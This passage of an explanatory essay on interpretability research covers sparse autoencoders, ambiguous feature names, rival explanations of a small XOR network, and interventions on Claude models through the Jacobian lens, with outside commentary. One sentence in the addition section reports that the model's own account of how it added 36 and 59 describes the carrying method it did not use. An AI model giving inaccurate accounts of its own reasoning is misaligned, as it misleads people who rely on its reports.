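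When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the activations contained enough information to recover them. BatchTopK, a similar method that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The theorem applies to an autoencoder whose error is close to the lowest possible, and ordinary training does not always produce one.

### The texts behind a name

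Even when the network and the autoencoder are fixed, the name someone gives a feature depends on which texts they use to interpret it. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, in which a unit seems to stand for one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another.

Peng and colleagues describe a latent that could easily cause such a mistake. In an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, it is active on texts about mathematical transforms, on a question about electrical transformers, and on "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which refers to the Transformers films and toys. Someone who read only mathematics texts would name it after the mathematical operation, while someone who read only film reviews would name it after the robots, and each name would predict the latent's activity well on the texts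 that person had read. In the autoencoder with 131,072 latents, these meanings have separate latents.

The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on the text used to train it. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two autoencoders shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. They compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a collection. Its directions matched in at most 15 per cent of cases, and usually in about 1 per cent, so the autoencoders depend much less on the text than this older method does.

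Differences in the text don't explain all of this disagreement, since autoencoders trained on the same text also learn different features. The agreement is hard to interpret too, because one of the five collections contained the other four, so some pairs shared texts. Even the shared features may reflect only regularities in the data, since Peng and colleagues say that an autoencoder recovers what is frequent in its training text.

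### Several explanations of one small network

Other tools for explaining networks besides autoencoders also give more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

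The first method looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interprets the units in it. The circuit's error is the share of inputs for which its answer differs from the whole network's. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits with an error of zero. They also found several ways to read the units of a single circuit as logic gates, all consistent with how activity passes from one layer to the next.

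The second method starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks for "the first input but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. To test an algorithm, a researcher gives one of its intermediate steps the value it would have for a different input, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The score is the share of changes after which they do. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and the same network scored perfectly on both, in several different places.

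Finding several circuits need not be a contradiction, because a network may contain redundant parts that can each do the task. Two algorithms are harder to reconcile, since they imply different intermediate calculations. The small size of the task probably makes it easier to find conflicting algorithms. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a hidden unit has at most four activity levels. If all four differ, there are 14 ways to sort them into 0s and 1s that use both values. The unit can therefore be read as "and", "or" or any of twelve other functions, unless the rest of the network rules some of them out.

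A task with more inputs would rule out more of these readings, but a larger network would also offer many more places to look for an algorithm. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in a language model, because it can't be searched exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, or could require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The first option is enough for someone who wants to change what the network does, but it doesn't settle whether a unit really stands for "or".

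## Evidence from large language models

Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively, so researchers test their interpretations of its features by ablating a feature, amplifying it, or replacing it with another. They need a specific prediction because almost any large change to a layer disturbs the output. If a feature stands for French text, ablating it should make French answers less likely, not just make all answers worse. As a control, researchers make an equally large change in a random direction to measure how much of the effect is general disturbance. Replacement is the most demanding test because researchers have to name the new answer in advance, and few random changes would produce it.

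A successful intervention shows that the model uses the feature on the tested inputs, but not that the feature reflects the structure of the task. For example, if a network tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, removing its snow feature would change its answers as predicted, even though snow is not part of the difference between the two animals.

### One question in three languages

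In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They extracted its features with a method related to sparse autoencoders, so the doubts about those apply here too.

In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the active features were specific to the language of the question, but all three languages shared others, including those for smallness and for opposites. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.

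The three questions have almost no tokens in common, so the shared features can't depend on the spelling of particular words. A feature that reflects task structure should persist across languages in this way, but a feature that reflects only a pattern in the training data could too. English, French and Chinese texts describe the same world, and many are translations of one another, so a pattern in one language often recurs in the others. If texts in all three languages repeated the same stereotype about a profession, a shared feature could represent that stereotype.

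### Adding 36 and 59

Addition has a known structure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features represents the approximate size of the sum and another represents its last digit, which depends only on the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. The model's own explanation is poor evidence about these features, because when someone asks how it got the answer, its reply describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

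Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, and the rule holds for all whole numbers. The estimate of the sum's size is less reliable. If it narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5, but if it leaves twenty, two of them do, such as 95 and 105. A model that relied only on these two groups of features would therefore tend to make errors of exactly ten. A pupil who forgets to carry is also off by ten, but always too low, and never in a sum such as 32 + 45, which needs no carrying. Williams and colleagues recommend this sort of evidence because patterns of failure can show which algorithm a system uses.

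In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about several openly available language models. They found that the models did arithmetic with many separate units rather than a single algorithm. Each unit responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers that fitted it. The right answer usually scored highest because it fitted the most patterns.

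A model that does arithmetic with a collection of heuristics may still have learned some of the structure of arithmetic, because a rule that covers only some cases can be exactly true. "A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5" covers only one of the hundred combinations of last digits, but it has no exceptions. A hundred such rules, one for each combination, would give the last digit of every sum. Whether a collection of heuristics reflects the task depends on whether each rule holds throughout its range and whether together they cover all the cases.

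### Words that a model could say

In a second Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. "Global workspace" refers to a theory of the brain in which a small selection of information becomes available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found representations of these concepts with a new tool, the Jacobian lens.

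1. They fed the model a text and calculated how a tiny change to a layer's activations at one position would change the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian.
2. They averaged the tables over positions and over a thousand texts. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations of layer ℓ at position t, the result is J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ from t onwards.
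3. They multiplied J(ℓ) by the weights that turn the final layer into a score for each token. This gives one direction in layer ℓ for every token in the vocabulary, which on average raises that token's score now or later in the text.

Averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from the effects of one particular text. Only about 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words.

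### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The researchers exchange two concepts by writing the activations as an amount of each concept's lens direction plus a remainder, then swapping the two amounts. For example, if the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then the activations (2, 0, 5) contain two units of "spider", none of "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, they contain two units of "ant" and none of "spider", so they become (1.2, 1.6, 5).

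Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant" there, the model's top answer became 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials with the smaller Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

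Swapping the answers directly took effect later in the network than swapping the animals, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" already partly represents "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

As a further control, they represented each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging the activations for texts that imply it. They split this average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each separately.

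| What they swapped | Predicted answer (90 questions) |
|---|---|
| The lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the average inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance but most of the effect on the answer. Measures that compare whole layers by similarity or distance may therefore mostly reflect activity that matters little to an answer. The comparison favours the J-space to some extent, since the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. But the lens selects the "spider" direction for making the model say "spider", which does not guarantee that the direction will affect the model's answer about the number of legs.

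If many parts of the model use the same feature, one swap should work for many questions. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, however, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its features for numbers may not match the lens directions for the number words.

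When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rise to the top of the lens's readout in successive layers. The lens shows the order of the steps in this longer calculation but not how the model performs each one, so it adds to the 2025 account of addition without replacing it.

### Present but unused

Whether a model uses a feature can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages that never named the language they were written in, such as Spanish, and set four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called the passage French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across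 eight passages.

A researcher with only the readout might have concluded that the model uses this feature whenever it writes Spanish. The model must have information about the language somewhere to continue the passage, but it evidently uses another representation for this task.

In a second experiment, line length entered the J-space only when a question required it. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to keep track of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the lens as the model wrote, however, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

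The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

### What outside researchers dispute

Anthropic invited three groups of outside researchers to comment and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). All three considered the work important but disagreed with parts of its interpretation.

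Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. With two junior researchers, he repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the multilingual results and found that swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of a mistake or because the model is less capable.

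On the two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden concept. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". If so, changing "France" also changes "Paris" directly, without a second step. He thinks the comparison of depths rules this out for Claude, but his own test does not show that Qwen answers in two steps.

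He also doubts the multilingual evidence. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens displayed the English words "big" and "bigger", and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". But the English and Chinese tokens for a concept probably have similar directions, so changing one also changes the other. English tokens may also rank highly just because their vectors are longer, which would be an artefact of the readout. The swap is better evidence that the two languages share a representation than that the model thinks in English.

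The other commentators question the comparison with the brain. Butlin and colleagues, from research groups that study the possible consciousness of AI systems, find good evidence for a privileged set of representations but not yet for a unified workspace. The lens selects directions that have wide effects, so finding those effects doesn't show that the directions share a mechanism. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache add that information enters the human workspace in an all-or-nothing way. The study had not fully demonstrated this for the J-space, although experiments added after their first draft suggest it. These objections concern how the features are organised, and the results of the individual swaps could be valid even if the comparison is wrong.

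### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about features by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. They give the example of activations that seem connected to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
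|---|---|---|
| Observation: the activations predict refusals | One can read refusal from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work against new tricks |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused a refusal on that prompt | The change would do the same on other prompts |

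By this standard, sparse autoencoders and the automatic explanations of their latents provide only observations, even when researchers describe the latents as controlling something. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but it does not show that the behaviour arises only there.

Researchers can run the same prompt again with one change to a network's activations, which establishes what that change does. It is harder to establish whether Sonnet would have answered 6 if it had misidentified the animal as an ant. The swap would have to change everything that this mistake would change and nothing else, but it leaves the other activations as they were, and those still come from a question about webs. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without data in which someone has varied the concept in a controlled way.

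### Beyond the tested inputs

An average over test questions supports predictions about new questions only if the new ones come from the same source. If the 50 two-step questions were a random sample with one trial each, a 70 per cent success rate would be compatible with a true rate between about 56 and 81 per cent. That range accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for a change in the kind of question, such as one with five steps or a hidden concept that has no single token. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed.

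In the 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly active in its lens direction. A researcher can therefore check how active a feature is on a new input before relying on it. Strong activity alone does not show that a task uses the feature, since "Spanish" appeared just as often in tasks that did not use it as in tasks that did.

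Results are safer to extend along a dimension that the experiments have already varied. Since the features for "small" work in English, French and Chinese, it is reasonable to expect them to work in German, though less so in a language with few texts in the training data. Experiments on adding two-digit numbers give no such support for longer ones. To find a sum near 100 from its last digit and an estimate, the model needs an estimate accurate to about one part in ten. For a sum near a million, the estimate has to be accurate to one part in 100,000, unless the model has other features for the digits in between. Two numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 whatever their length, but only tests on longer numbers can show whether the model still uses the same feature to find that digit.
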